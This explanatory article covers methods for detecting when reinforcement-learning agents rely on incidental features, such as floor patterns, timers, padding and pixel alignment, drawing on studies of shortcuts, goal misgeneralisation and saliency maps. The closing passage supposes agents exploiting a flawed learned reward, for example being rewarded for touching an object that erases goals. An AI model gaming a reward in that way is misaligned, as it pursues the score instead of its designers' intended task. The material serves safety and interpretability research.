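# Detecting when a trained agent relies on incidental features of its environment

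## What it means for an agent to rely on an incidental feature

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, to act. The agent tries out actions in a game, a simulator or the physical world, receives a numerical reward based on the results, and adjusts its behavior to collect more reward. This procedure does not specify what the agent should look at, so the agent can score highly while its decisions depend on something that has no part in the task, such as the pattern of the floor or the place where an object usually stands. Woods, Grushin and colleagues (2024), in *Combining AI control systems and human decision support via robustness and criticality*, found an apparent case in an agent playing the Atari game Beamrider, whose choices seemed to depend on the position of the background gridlines. The finding surprised them. Such cases are difficult to detect because an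 examiner has to find a dependence that she had no particular reason to suspect.

### An agent in a maze

A very small game is enough to define the terms. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya et al., 2021) uses a T-shaped maze. The agent walks one square at a time, and the episode ends when it reaches either end of the crossbar. One end holds a pill, which brings a reward. The floor is either grass or sand.

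The state of the environment is the full description of the game at one moment, including where the agent stands, where the pill lies, and what covers the floor. The observation is what the agent receives, and it can contain less information than the state. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, for example, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) read the state from the console's 128 bytes of memory, while the networks they studied received the screen image of 160 by 210 pixels.

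An agent's policy, π(a | o), is the learned rule that gives the probability of action a for observation o. (If the agent has a memory, the policy also depends on the memory's contents.) *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) describes the agent's goal as a policy that maximises the expected return, which is the reward added up over time. Training pushes only towards that goal. Déletang and colleagues trained one agent, A, only in mazes where sand went with a pill on the left and grass with a pill on the right. They trained another, B, on all four combinations. Agent A could earn full reward either by heading for the pill or by going left on sand and right on grass.

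An incidental feature is a property of the observation that, given everything else observed, carries no information the intended task needs. In agent A's training mazes, the floor carries perfect information about the pill, but the pill is in plain view, so a player who looks at it learns nothing more from the floor. A task-relevant feature is one that a good solver of the intended task must take into account. The floor is task-relevant in another maze by the same researchers, where the agent sees only one square around itself and a tile of grass or sand at the start marks which end holds the reward. An agent that ignored the tile would choose the wrong end half the time. Less obvious cases need a formal test of relevance, which requires first stating the intended task.

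### The measure of reliance

An agent relies on a feature if its policy's choices change when the feature changes and the rest of the situation stays as it was. To put a number on this, take an observation o, make a twin that differs from it only in the feature F, and subtract:

π(a | o with F = f) − π(a | o with F = f′)

A value of 0 means the feature makes no difference to that action in that situation, while 1 or −1 means the feature alone determines whether the agent takes the action.

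*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) defines the average of this quantity for image classifiers as the expected output when one sets the feature to one value, minus the expected output when one sets it to the other. Setting a feature differs from selecting episodes that already have it. In agent A's training mazes, every episode with a sandy floor also has the pill on the left, so someone who selects those episodes cannot tell whether the floor or the pill drew the agent left. Setting the floor to sand, which the literature on causation writes as do(F = sand), removes the link between the floor and the pill.

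When Déletang and colleagues observed the agents without intervening, both went to the pill's end in about 99% of runs. They then changed the floor at random. Agent A's probability of going left differed by 0.98 between the two floors, while Agent B's differed by 0.01, which is no more than chance would produce in the 1,000 runs behind the estimate. When they moved the pill instead, the difference was 0.01 for A and 0.99 for B. (The paper's table pairs each floor with the opposite end from its text, which changes the sign of A's figure but not its size.) Agent A's reliance on the floor is a shortcut, meaning that it earns reward in training only because of a correlation that need not hold elsewhere. When the floor no longer predicted the pill's location, A reached the pill about half the time.

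An average effect can hide an agent's reliance on a feature. Suppose that sand on the floor raises the probability of going left by 0.6 in half of all situations and lowers it by 0.6 in the other half. The average effect is zero, even though the floor affects every decision. *CEBaB* (2022), a paper on language-processing models, defines both an effect for an individual case, with that case's background circumstances held fixed, and an effect for cases in general. The individual effect helps explain why the agent turned left just now, while the general effect helps show how much the floor matters over a whole run. Averaging the absolute sizes of the individual effects keeps them from cancelling.

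"The rest of the situation stays as it was" also assumes that the examiner can change one feature alone. Goyal and colleagues note that this may fail when features exclude one another. For example, nobody can add grass to a square and leave the sand untouched, so the floor has to count as one feature with two values. Repainting a floor is easy in a simulator. For photographs, Goyal and colleagues trained a generative network to produce the altered versions, but they warn that such a network can learn the correlations it is meant to break and add cars when asked for bicycles.

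### Four claims that are easy to run together

Consider four statements about the floor of the maze.

1. The network encodes the floor: its internal activity contains enough to recover whether the floor is grass or sand.
2. The floor shows up in an explanation of the agent's behaviour.
3. Changing the floor changes the agent's action.
4. Changing the floor changes the reward the agent earns.

Only the statement about action describes reliance. Each of the first three can be true while the next is false, and a toy network shows this for the first two. Let p be +1 when the pill is on the left and −1 when it is on the right. Let f be +1 for sand and −1 for grass. The network computes both numbers from the picture, forms z = 4p + wf, where w is a fixed weight, and goes left with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

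When w is 0, the network still computes f, so anyone who inspects its inner workings can identify the floor without error. But the output doesn't depend on f. With the pill on the left, the agent goes left with probability 0.98 on both sand and grass. An explanation based on how the output responds to f would correctly give the floor a score of zero, even though the network encodes it.

Real networks also encode features of their input easily. Anand and colleagues used linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a game variable, such as the ball's position, from a network's internal activity. On Breakout, probes attached to a network with random weights averaged 0.51, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.17 for a guess that ignores the screen. The network was untrained, so no learned decision could have depended on what the probes recovered. Presumably a random network transforms the image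 but preserves most of the information in it.

If w is still 0 but we explain the agent by listing the features that correlate with its choices in the training mazes, the floor comes out at the top of the list, even though repainting it would change nothing. This happens because sand always came with a pill on the left in those mazes, so the agent went left nearly every time there was sand. Goyal and colleagues found the same error in TCAV, a published method that scores how much a human-chosen concept matters to a class. They trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, using images where 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. With enough training data, the network learned to ignore colour, and flipping a bar's colour had no effect on its prediction. TCAV still gave colour a score of 1.0, though it had correctly given zero on a balanced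 set of bars. Goyal and colleagues say the correlation between colour and class "probably" caused the error, which fits the difference between the two sets.

An agent's actions can depend on an incidental feature even when its reward does not. Suppose a pillar stands in the corridor with equally short routes around it, and the agent passes it on the left when the floor is sand and on the right when it is grass. Changing the floor changes the agent's route every time, but the agent always collects the pill. Déletang and colleagues measured something similar in a room where a key opened a door with a reward behind it. Opening the door in advance lowered the probability that one of their agents fetched the key from 0.998 to 0.513, but the agent got the reward in 96% of runs with the door closed and 99.5% with it open. Unlike the floor, the door is relevant to the task, but the result still shows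 that a large change in behaviour, including many unnecessary trips for the key, can have little effect on reward.

The amount of reward lost by changing an action also varies from moment to moment. In Beamrider, Woods and colleagues estimated how much reward their agent would lose by taking the worst available action for one step. The estimate was 2.95 in a quiet scene, where the agent favored left over right by 52% to 48%, and between 20 and 29 in three scenes where it had to deal with an obstacle. A feature that tipped the agent from left to right in the quiet scene would count as reliance by the measure above, but the agent would lose very little reward. An agent can therefore rely on the floor's appearance and still keep a steady score when the floor changes. Its score can also drop without such reliance, since sand might slow the agent down without changing any of its choices.

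### Unknown to whom

Somebody must name F before the measure can be applied. An unknown unknown is a factor in the agent's decisions that its examiners have not thought of, and a known unknown is one they have thought of but not yet tested. The same feature can therefore be a known unknown to one person and an unknown unknown to another. Déletang and colleagues assume that the agent's trainer and the analyst who studies it share no information. The trainer chose the mazes and so has an obvious reason to suspect the floor, but for the analyst it is an unknown unknown until she thinks of varying it. In such a small maze that happens quickly, and the researchers say they could spot the floor by eye. They do not expect this to work in general, and they call coming up with the right hypotheses and experiments the main challenge of their method.

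Woods and colleagues use this point to argue for a different kind of decision support tool. They describe existing tools as letting a user query a body of data, then ask further queries based on the answers until satisfied. Because the user chooses every query, these tools help only with questions the user knows to ask, which are the known knowns and known unknowns. They propose starting instead with an agent trained to make the decisions and displaying what it takes into account, whether or not anyone asked about it.

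The argument seems right about how a search begins, but it seems to overstate somewhat the limits on where the search can lead. Woods and colleagues grant that one answer can prompt the next question, and a user who follows such a chain may arrive at something she would never have put on a list. Their own tools also need a person to look at the pictures and notice what is odd in them. Woods and colleagues offer case studies and leave trials with human users to later work, so how often people notice is an open question.

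They cite Pawson, Wong and Owen (2011), *Known Knowns, Known Unknowns, Unknown Unknowns*, for the vocabulary, though it is a study of public policy rather than trained agents. The phrase is older: American defence contractors used it in the 1960s, and Donald Rumsfeld made it famous in 2002. Pawson, Wong and Owen ask whether the evidence is strong enough to justify a ban on smoking in cars that carry children. They identify the many assumptions behind such a law and weigh the evidence for each. Some hold up well, while others remain unproven and may be unknowable. They conclude that this is normal for evidence-based policy, whose point is the "steady conversion" of unknowns to knowns.

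The phrase means something slightly different in the Beamrider example than it does in policy. In the smoking case, the unknowns are facts about the world that bear on a decision. Woods and colleagues first use the phrase in the same sense, for something a human decision-maker may have missed about the situation. When they discuss the gridlines, they use it for a factor in the agent's own decisions, which may be of no use to the human. This later sense is the one that matters for detecting incidental reliance.

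### Where to look, and in what order

Display elements and background lines are among the features one might suspect of being incidental. Anand and colleagues labelled 308 game variables across 22 Atari games, and 49 of them are scores, clocks, remaining lives or other displays. These include the oxygen meter in Seaquest, which a good player has to watch, so being part of the display does not make a feature incidental.

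Absolute position is a less conspicuous incidental feature. Déletang and colleagues trained an agent in a square room where the reward was always in the southern quarter. The agent collected the reward in 99% of runs there, but in only 23% when they moved it to the north, so its skill depended largely on the reward's usual location. In a competitive game, an agent can rely on the habits of one opponent when the intended task is to beat opponents in general. Agents built on language models mostly receive text, and the incidental features they may rely on include formatting cues, such as the order of a list of options or the style of a heading.

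An investigation starts with a search that needs no hypothesis and can find some features nobody had thought to suspect. The examiner then changes a suspected feature and observes whether the agent's choices change. If the agent does rely on the feature, she still has to decide whether the reliance is incidental and whether anything needs fixing. The search method also needs checking on agents with known dependences, because finding nothing means little if the method misses most dependences.

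## Why such reliance is hard to foresee and hard to see in scores

An agent's score counts the reward it collects, so two agents that take the same actions get the same score even if they use different parts of the screen. In training, several features often lead to the same actions. Which feature an agent uses depends on what the training levels have in common, the agent's habits, how easily a network learns each feature, and how the network processes an image.

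### Features that track progress

In the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, the character runs through a level from left to right while a timer counts up in the corner of the screen. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Song, Jiang and colleagues trained agents on 47 levels of the game, rewarding them for moving further right, and tested them on 11 new levels. They then drew saliency maps, which show how strongly each region of the input affects the agent's output. The maps highlighted the timer and scoreboard.

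Song and colleagues also trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard, with no character, enemies or ground, and it still reached the training target, a reward of 5,000. This can work because the game is deterministic. The same button presses at the same moments always have the same result, so the agent can choose each press from the time alone. The experiment shows that the scoreboard is enough for a high training score, but an agent that sees the whole screen might still ignore the scoreboard.

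In a third experiment, the researchers covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training. Average reward on the new levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs. The display had apparently reduced reward on new levels, though covering it helped by only about 10%. The gain may have been small because the rectangle left other clues visible. The saliency maps also highlighted clouds and background textures, which track progress too because they slide backwards as the character runs forwards.

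To study the problem without the complications of a real game, Song and colleagues wrote the observation as

o = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

Here, s is the state of the game and θ identifies the level. The function f produces the part of the picture that means the same thing in every level, such as the character and the monsters, while g_θ produces the part specific to one level, such as the background. The function h combines the two. The rules and rewards are the same in every level. The generalisation gap is the average reward on the training levels minus the expected reward over all levels of that kind. A policy that ignores g_θ earns the same reward in every level, so its gap is zero. A gap therefore means that the policy relies on the incidental part, but a policy can also do so without a gap, because its actions can change without losing reward.

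The simplest version of this model shows why the training score is uninformative. Let f and g_θ each encode the full state, and let the best action be a = Ps, where P is a fixed matrix. With a single training level, the policy can take a share α of its action from the first encoding and the rest from the second:

a = αPs + (1 − α)Ps = Ps

Every value of α gives the same action in every state, and therefore the same reward. In a new level, the second encoding changes but the policy still decodes it the old way, so the second part of the action is wrong. For a one-step version of the problem, Song and colleagues prove that gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights, cannot remove this second part once the random starting weights have introduced it. In simulations with many steps, the gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of incidental inputs. Adding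 layers to the policy reduced the gap.

Testing an agent on new levels exposes this kind of reliance only if the incidental feature differs in them. In CoinRun, a platform game with program-generated levels, the agent starts on the left and is rewarded for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agents learned to handle obstacles and layouts that varied between levels. But when the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level. No number of new levels from the training program would have revealed this, because the coin was in the same place in all of them.

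Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new setting but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its designers intended. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Agents trained without any such levels did not ignore the coin entirely, since they missed it less often than a policy that could not see it.

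Even after seeing the failure, the researchers had to work out whether the agent was heading right or heading for the wall. They built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through, and it did so all 114 times it reached the wall, which favours the first explanation. Training also used a critic, a second network that estimates future reward and guides what the policy learns. The critic gave its highest values to positions just left of the wall, and its estimates were about the same with or without a coin in view. The policy and the critic had therefore learned to depend on different features of the same levels, and neither depended mainly on the coin.

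### Correlations that the agent creates

The CoinRun researchers chose where to put the coin, so they knew about the correlation in advance. An agent can also create correlations through its own behaviour. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this policy confounding and illustrate it with a small maze.

At the start of the maze, the agent sees a green or purple signal. It must then walk to the far end and enter the goal of the same colour. The reward is +1 for the right goal and −1 for the wrong one, with a further −0.1 for each step. The agent always sees its own location, but it sees the signal only once and has to remember it. Early in training, the agent wanders, and its location doesn't indicate which signal it saw. Later it consistently takes the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one. Being on the upper path then always means that the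 signal was green, so the agent can forget the signal and choose a goal by location alone.

The formal definition compares what the agent experiences with what would happen if someone else placed it in a situation. Let Φ(s) be the part of the state s that the agent's network takes into account. The policy π confounds Φ if, for some state and action a,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

or if the same inequality holds for the probabilities of what comes next. The left side is the reward when the agent follows π and reaches a state that looks like Φ(s). The right side covers every state that looks like Φ(s), including those that π never visits. In the maze, suppose Φ keeps only the location, and take the green goal. The left side is +1, because the agent goes there only after a green signal. The right side is either +1 or −1, depending on the signal.

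Suau and colleagues tested this by adding a patch of ice that made the agent slide from one path to the other. Every resulting route was also possible in the original maze. They trained the agents with PPO, a common algorithm that learns only from data collected by the current policy. The agents' return in the icy maze rose at first, then fell as they committed to their usual paths. An agent could therefore pass the ice test early in training and develop the fault later.

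The researchers also tested how much the policy relied on the remembered signal. They took sequences of observations, switched the signal from green to purple, left everything else alone, and measured how much the action probabilities changed, which is the comparison that defines reliance. At the start of training, the signal had almost no effect anywhere. After 10,000 steps, it had a strong effect in the cell at the end of the upper path. By 100,000 steps, that effect had disappeared, and the effect at the starting cell had grown.

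The agent in this maze needs to know its location, and its mistake is to ignore it. The same mechanism can also make an agent depend on a purely incidental feature. Suau and colleagues describe another grid in which the agent sees its location and the number of steps so far. If it always starts in the same cell and takes the same route, it can infer its location from the step count, so the policy can rely on the step count alone. They offer this as an explanation of the Sonic result. It fits well because it accounts for the agent that could train on the scoreboard alone, but their own experiments were all in small grids, and they leave open how common the problem is in realistic settings.

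More varied experience helps, though not reliably. DQN, an algorithm that learns from stored records of earlier behaviour, coped with the ice when it stored 100,000 steps, but its performance declined when it stored only the latest 10,000. Replacing 20% of the PPO agent's actions with random ones prevented the decline in the icy maze, but not in another grid where the agent had to fetch a key before opening a door.

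A later paper, *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025), examines a training signal called the advantage, which is the value of an action in a given state minus the average value of the states that look the same to the agent. Suau shows that using it is equivalent to multiplying each state-action pair by 1 − p, where p is the pair's probability given what the agent takes into account. If the agent has the key on 95% of its visits to a location and always takes the same action there, visits with the key get a weight of 0.05 and visits without it get 0.95. In three simple environments, agents trained with the advantage handled unfamiliar routes, while agents trained on unadjusted action values did not. But PPO normally uses the advantage already, and the PPO agents in the icy maze still failed. Suau finds that the batch size and the way a program rescales the advantages can make a large difference, so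 an examiner who had only a description of the task could not predict whether the habit would form.

### Easy features and random seeds

When several features predict reward equally well, an agent tends to learn the easiest one. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022) placed an agent in a small room with four objects and rewarded it for walking to the one that differed from the rest in colour, shape, texture or position. Position meant the kind of place an object occupied, such as a corner or the middle of the room, and was a legitimate part of the task.

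Agents that learned from reward alone mastered episodes where the relevant difference was position. They partly learned colour but generally failed to learn shape or texture, and chose correctly 61.9% of the time overall. Agents that also had to predict sentences describing the objects and explaining the rewards reached 91.3%, so the network was able to learn the harder features. When the researchers used only episodes where the relevant difference was shape or texture, agents without the sentences made some progress on those features. That comparison used two training runs per condition, but it suggests that an easy feature can hold back the learning of a harder one.

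In another experiment, the rewarded object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so an agent could earn full reward by using any of them. Lampinen and colleagues then tested the agents in rooms where one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture. The agents chose by colour 55.4% of the time, by shape 24.2% and by texture 15.4%. The experiment shows that an agent's reliance can be spread over several features, much like the shares α and 1 − α in the model of Song and colleagues. Position played no part in this test, so we can't infer whether the agents would have relied on it more than on colour.

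Given these results, an examiner could reasonably start by ranking features by difficulty and suspecting the easiest first, but a study of one apparent preference shows the limits of this approach. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which looks like a preference for colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, investigated this by training over 1,000 agents in a simplified maze and testing them on over 10 million episodes.

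First they trained 100 agents on the yellow line, changing only the random seed, a number that fixed the network's starting weights and the selection of training levels. Most of the agents preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as before. But when the line was green, many preferred the line while others still preferred the gem. This is probably because the agents learned to detect yellow in different ways. An agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue light, and a yellow object is bright in both the red and the green grid, so the agent can use either one to find the yellow line. An agent that learned to use the green grid would treat a green line as its goal, while one that learned to use the red grid would tend to miss the green line and go to the gem.

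To check this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents against a black background and offered them a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, though many had no strong preference. An agent's choice between these lines accounted for 56% of the variation between agents in whether they chose a yellow gem over a red line (R² = 0.56). They had expected a closer relationship, so the colour grids are probably only part of the explanation.

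An agent's skill was at best a weak clue to its preference. When the first 100 agents chose between a green line and a yellow gem, most navigated competently, although they differed in which object they preferred. In the test with a red and a green line, the agents that preferred red lost some skill, while those that preferred green did not. Some preferences were also very rare. Among 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining good at the maze. An examiner who trains five or ten copies will see the common preferences but will probably miss one like this. Findings from a thorough study of a single agent may also no longer hold after that agent is retrained with a new seed.

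### Position and pixel alignment

Agents that play from images usually use a convolutional network, which slides a small filter over the picture and applies the same weights at every place. This makes the network respond to an object in roughly the same way wherever the object appears. The response still depends somewhat on position because of two ordinary design choices, padding and strides, though people often assume it does not.

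Padding adds a border, usually of zeros, so that the filter can also be centred on pixels at the edge. For example, a filter might add each pixel to its two neighbours in a row of five pixels, each with the value 1. With a zero beyond each end, the output is 2, 3, 3, 3, 2. A second pass gives 5, 8, 9, 8, 5. The values now depend on how far each pixel is from the nearest edge, and later layers can use them to compute absolute position.

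*Mind the Pad* (Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) found that padding can do practical harm. A traffic-light detector would recognise a light in one frame of a road scene and miss it in the next, after the light had moved slightly up or down in the image. When the researchers gave the network an image of all zeros, its internal activity was distorted in a one-pixel strip at the border, which grew thicker in later layers and eventually spread inwards. This distortion produced a band in which the detector could miss clearly visible lights. One light scored only 7% inside the band but scored highly when the researchers shifted the whole image up or down. Filling the border with mirrored pixel values instead of zeros let the detector find lights in that band.

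Networks also learn to use the padded border. *Padding Aware Neurons* (2023) estimates that at least 1.5% to 3% of the filters in deep convolutional networks specialise in finding and using this border. In the image classifiers it examines, this information changes the probabilities the network assigns to most classes.

Strides are the other source of trouble. A network may move its filter two or more pixels at a time to save computation. Suppose a filter adds two neighbouring pixels and moves by two, so it covers pixels 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8. The network then subtracts 1 from each sum and replaces negative results with 0. The table shows what happens when a bright bar two pixels wide moves right.

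| Row of pixels | Sums from the filter | Final output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 0, 2, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| 0 0 0 1 1 0 0 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0 0 0 0 1 1 0 0 | 0, 0, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |

Shifting the bar by two pixels moves the response along by one place, as it should, but shifting it by one pixel removes the response, because the bar then straddles two positions of the filter and neither sum is large enough. An agent that acts on this output would behave differently depending on whether the bar starts at an odd or an even pixel. Real networks have many filters and can compensate for such losses, but only if training rewards it.

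Padding and strides can also interact. Many image classifiers take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. Alsallakh and colleagues show that in several popular designs, a filter moving two pixels at a time uses the padding at the left and top of the picture but not at the right and bottom, which made the filters lopsided. Enlarging the pictures to 225 by 225, with no new image content, and retraining made the filters much more symmetrical and raised accuracy by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points in five networks.

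These experiments used classifiers and detectors, so they show that convolutional networks can pick up position and alignment, but they don't show how often agents base decisions on them. Agents often train in conditions that would encourage such reliance. In the two-dimensional room of Lampinen and colleagues, each square was 9 pixels wide, and the network's first filters were 9 pixels wide and moved 9 pixels at a time, so an object always fit exactly within one filter position. The researchers had a sensible reason for this design, but it meant that the agent had no training in recognising an object shifted by a few pixels.

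### Listing what training held constant

Before searching, an examiner can list what never changed during training and what always changed together. In a simulator, she can record the state over many episodes and note which variables stayed constant and which rose or fell with the reward, the elapsed time or the agent's actions. For many Atari games, she can use the variables that Anand and colleagues labeled in the console's memory. In CoinRun, the list would include the coin's position, the wall beside it and the direction of travel. In Pong, it would include the opponent's paddle, which follows the ball.

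It makes sense to compile the list twice, once from random play and once from the trained agent's episodes. If two variables are unrelated in random play but closely related in the agent's episodes, the agent's behaviour created the correlation. Comparing the lists would reveal the link between path and signal in the icy maze, which does not appear in any description of the maze itself.

The list will still be incomplete, mainly because unlimited things stay constant and the examiner can list only those she has a name for. She would probably think of "yellow" before "bright in the green grid", and she might never consider whether objects start at odd or even pixels.

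The simulator's variables can also differ from what reaches the network. The original yellow-line maze shrank each image from 512 to 64 pixels across before passing it to the agent. Ramanauskas and Şimşek noticed that the shrinking made line-shaped objects disappear about half the time, and gems only about a fifth of the time. A log of the simulator's state would still have recorded a line in every training maze.

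Some behaviour is hard to anticipate even when the relevant object is on an examiner's list. Langosco and colleagues built a maze game in which the agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, but is rewarded only for opening chests. The collected keys are displayed in the top right corner of the screen. Occasionally the agent spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the displayed keys, even though there were still chests to open. An examiner could easily have listed the key display as something that changes with progress without guessing that the agent would try to collect those keys again.

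Finally, a list of candidate features doesn't show which ones a particular agent uses. The list would have been practically the same for each of the first 100 agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained on the yellow line, yet some of them chose the green line and others the yellow gem.

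## Searching with saliency maps

Saliency maps, like the ones that highlighted the timer in Sonic, cover the whole screen, so they can highlight features the examiner hadn't listed in advance, such as a clock or a strip of background.

### Blurring one patch at a time

One way to make a saliency map is to alter a small part of the image and measure how much the network's output changes. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) does this by blurring. Covering part of the image with a grey square would add new edges and a new colour that the network might respond to. Blurring a ball spreads out its pixels, which makes its position less certain without adding an object to the screen.

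For a frame I and a patch centred on pixel (i, j), the altered frame is

Φ(I, i, j) = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

Here, A is a blurred copy of the whole frame and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. M is a mask whose values are near 1 at the centre of the patch and fade towards 0 further away. Suppose M is 0.75 at a pixel whose brightness is 1 in the original and 0.2 in the blurred copy. The pixel's new brightness is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.4.

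The network then processes the altered frame, and the saliency of the patch is half the squared change in its outputs:

S(i, j) = ½ ‖π_u(original) − π_u(altered)‖²

Here π_u is the set of raw scores, one per action, that the network converts into probabilities. Greydanus and colleagues repeated this at every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 runs of the network for an 80 by 80 pixel frame. They made a second map in the same way from the critic's estimate of future reward.

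Here is an invented example with three actions: left, stay and right.

| Blurred patch | Raw scores | Saliency | Probability of left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0, 1.0, 0.0 | – | 0.67 |
| Ball | 1.0, 1.6, 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Empty corner | 2.0, 0.9, 0.0 | 0.005 | 0.68 |
| Score display | 3.0, 2.0, 1.0 | 1.50 | 0.67 |

Blurring the ball changes the three action scores by 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2, so its saliency is ½ × (1.00 + 0.36 + 0.04) = 0.70, and the agent now prefers to stay. Blurring the score display raises every action score by 1, so its saliency is 1.50, more than twice the ball's. The agent's choice stays the same, however, because the action probabilities depend only on the differences between the action scores. Greydanus and colleagues used raw action scores because the maps came out sharper, but an examiner looking for reliance should recompute the saliency of the brightest patches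 using the probabilities.

The method can also miss features that matter. Blurring an area of uniform colour does not change it. If the floor in the T-shaped maze were a plain sandy yellow, most of it would get a saliency of zero, even for the agent that turned left because of it. Repeated cues cause a similar problem. If one sandy tile is enough to trigger the network's response, blurring the tiles one at a time always leaves others in view. Larger patches or a change of colour would catch these cases, but might introduce something new for the network to respond to.

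### Gradient, object and attention maps

A gradient map shows the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel. Computing it is much faster than blurring because one backward pass through the network gives the derivatives for all the pixels. However, Greydanus and colleagues point out that the changes it measures may not look like anything that could happen in the game.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports gradient maps for an agent playing Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The maps were brightest beside the ball, apparently at the places where a ball would have changed the prediction most. They did not highlight the tunnel that the agent was digging through the bricks.

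Lapuschkin and colleagues preferred layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output score among the pixels. It works backward from the output, splitting each neuron's share among the neurons that feed it in proportion to their contributions. For example, if a neuron has a share of 6 and received contributions of 2 and 1, the neurons that made them get 4 and 2. LRP highlighted both the ball and the tunnel. But blurring is closer to the definition of reliance, which concerns what would happen if the input changed, because LRP's shares describe how the network arrived at its score.

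The best saliency method also depends on the size of the features. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, recommend gradients when each input value means something by itself, as in a grid where one pixel is one square. For ordinary game screens, where an object covers a block of pixels, they find blurring easier to interpret.

Object maps score each object on the screen by hiding the whole object. Saulières reproduces one for an agent moving right in Ms. Pac-Man. It highlights the character and the pills on her right, and gives no weight to the icon for a remaining life. Object maps are easier to read than maps of individual pixels, but a person or a program must first divide the screen into objects. They therefore suit an examiner who already suspects particular objects, since a feature that nobody counted as an object, such as a line in the background,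 would never get a score.

Attention maps come from a part of the network that weights regions of the image as the agent makes its decision. They are convenient for someone designing a new agent, but most ordinary agents have no such part. Adding one means training another agent, which may rely on different features.

Direct comparisons provide little evidence to settle the choice. Saulières reviews 238 papers on explaining reinforcement learning, and only 55 of them compare their explanations with those from other methods in the field.

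### A test with planted hints

Saliency maps are hard to check because nobody knows which features the network really uses. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) describes this as a general limitation of saliency methods and offers a fully known model of the Atari console as a reference for testing explanations. Greydanus and colleagues had already dealt with part of the problem by deliberately giving the agent a shortcut.

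They displayed a strong "expert" agent's most probable action at the top of every frame, using a row of pixels with one position for each action. They then trained new agents to predict the expert's choices from these frames. An agent could do this by reading the hint and ignoring the game. Control agents had the same training, but with random hint pixels.

After 3 million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level. Greydanus and colleagues could not tell the agents with useful hints from the control agents by watching them play, but the saliency maps differed clearly in all three games they tried. The maps highlighted the hint pixels for the agents with useful hints and the game for the control agents.

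This is good evidence that a map can expose a shortcut that is not visible in the agent's behaviour, although the conditions were favourable. The hint had its own place at the edge of the screen and revealed the whole answer, and the researchers knew where to look. The agents also learned by copying recorded choices (supervised imitation), not from reward. An agent trained on reward might combine several weak cues, and the pattern on the map would then be fainter and more scattered.

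Greydanus and colleagues also tested whether non-experts could use the maps. They showed 31 university students videos of two agents playing Breakout, one trained with useful hints and one a control, and asked which had the more robust strategy. The students watched the videos first without maps and then with them.

| Answer | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with useful hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
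| Control agent | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The number of students who chose the control agent rose from 11 to 18. The students also said what they thought each agent mainly looked at. For the agent with useful hints, 67.7% named the ball before they saw the maps, and 67.7% named the hint pixels afterwards.

The maps seem to have helped, but 13 students still did not choose the control agent, even with the hint pixels highlighted. Since everyone saw the plain videos first, some of the improvement may have come from watching the agents a second time. The students could also compare two agents side by side, whereas an examiner often has only one agent and no control.

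### Sensitivity and behaviour in a changed environment

Even if a saliency map correctly identifies a region that affects the output, the system may not fail when that region changes. Michaud and colleagues tested this on learned reward functions, which are networks that predict how much reward a situation deserves. Engineers use them to train agents when they can't write down the reward directly. The researchers trained the networks on rewards they already knew, so they could check the results.

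In the first environment, an agent moved around a grid of 11 by 11 pixels and earned a reward of 1 for covering a goal block, which was in either the top left or the bottom right corner. The network received a picture from before each move and another from after it. The correct method is to find the goal in the first picture and check whether the agent covers it in the second. But the gradient maps showed that the network responded almost entirely to the second picture.

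Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network was using a simpler rule, outputting 0 if a goal block is visible after the move and 1 otherwise. This rule works in training because the agent hides the block when it reaches it. They tested this guess on handmade images. When they removed the goal, the network output a reward close to 1. When they added a second goal, the reward was close to 0 even though the agent had just reached the first one. With many goals, the reward was negative.

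Michaud and colleagues then built an environment with a goal in both corners. The network's rewards were now wrong, but agents trained on them did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. Reaching a goal still earned about 0, while other positions earned slightly less than 0, so the agents had a reason to reach a goal. They add that the same network could fail completely in another environment. For example, if touching some object erased all the goals, the network would reward the agent for touching it.

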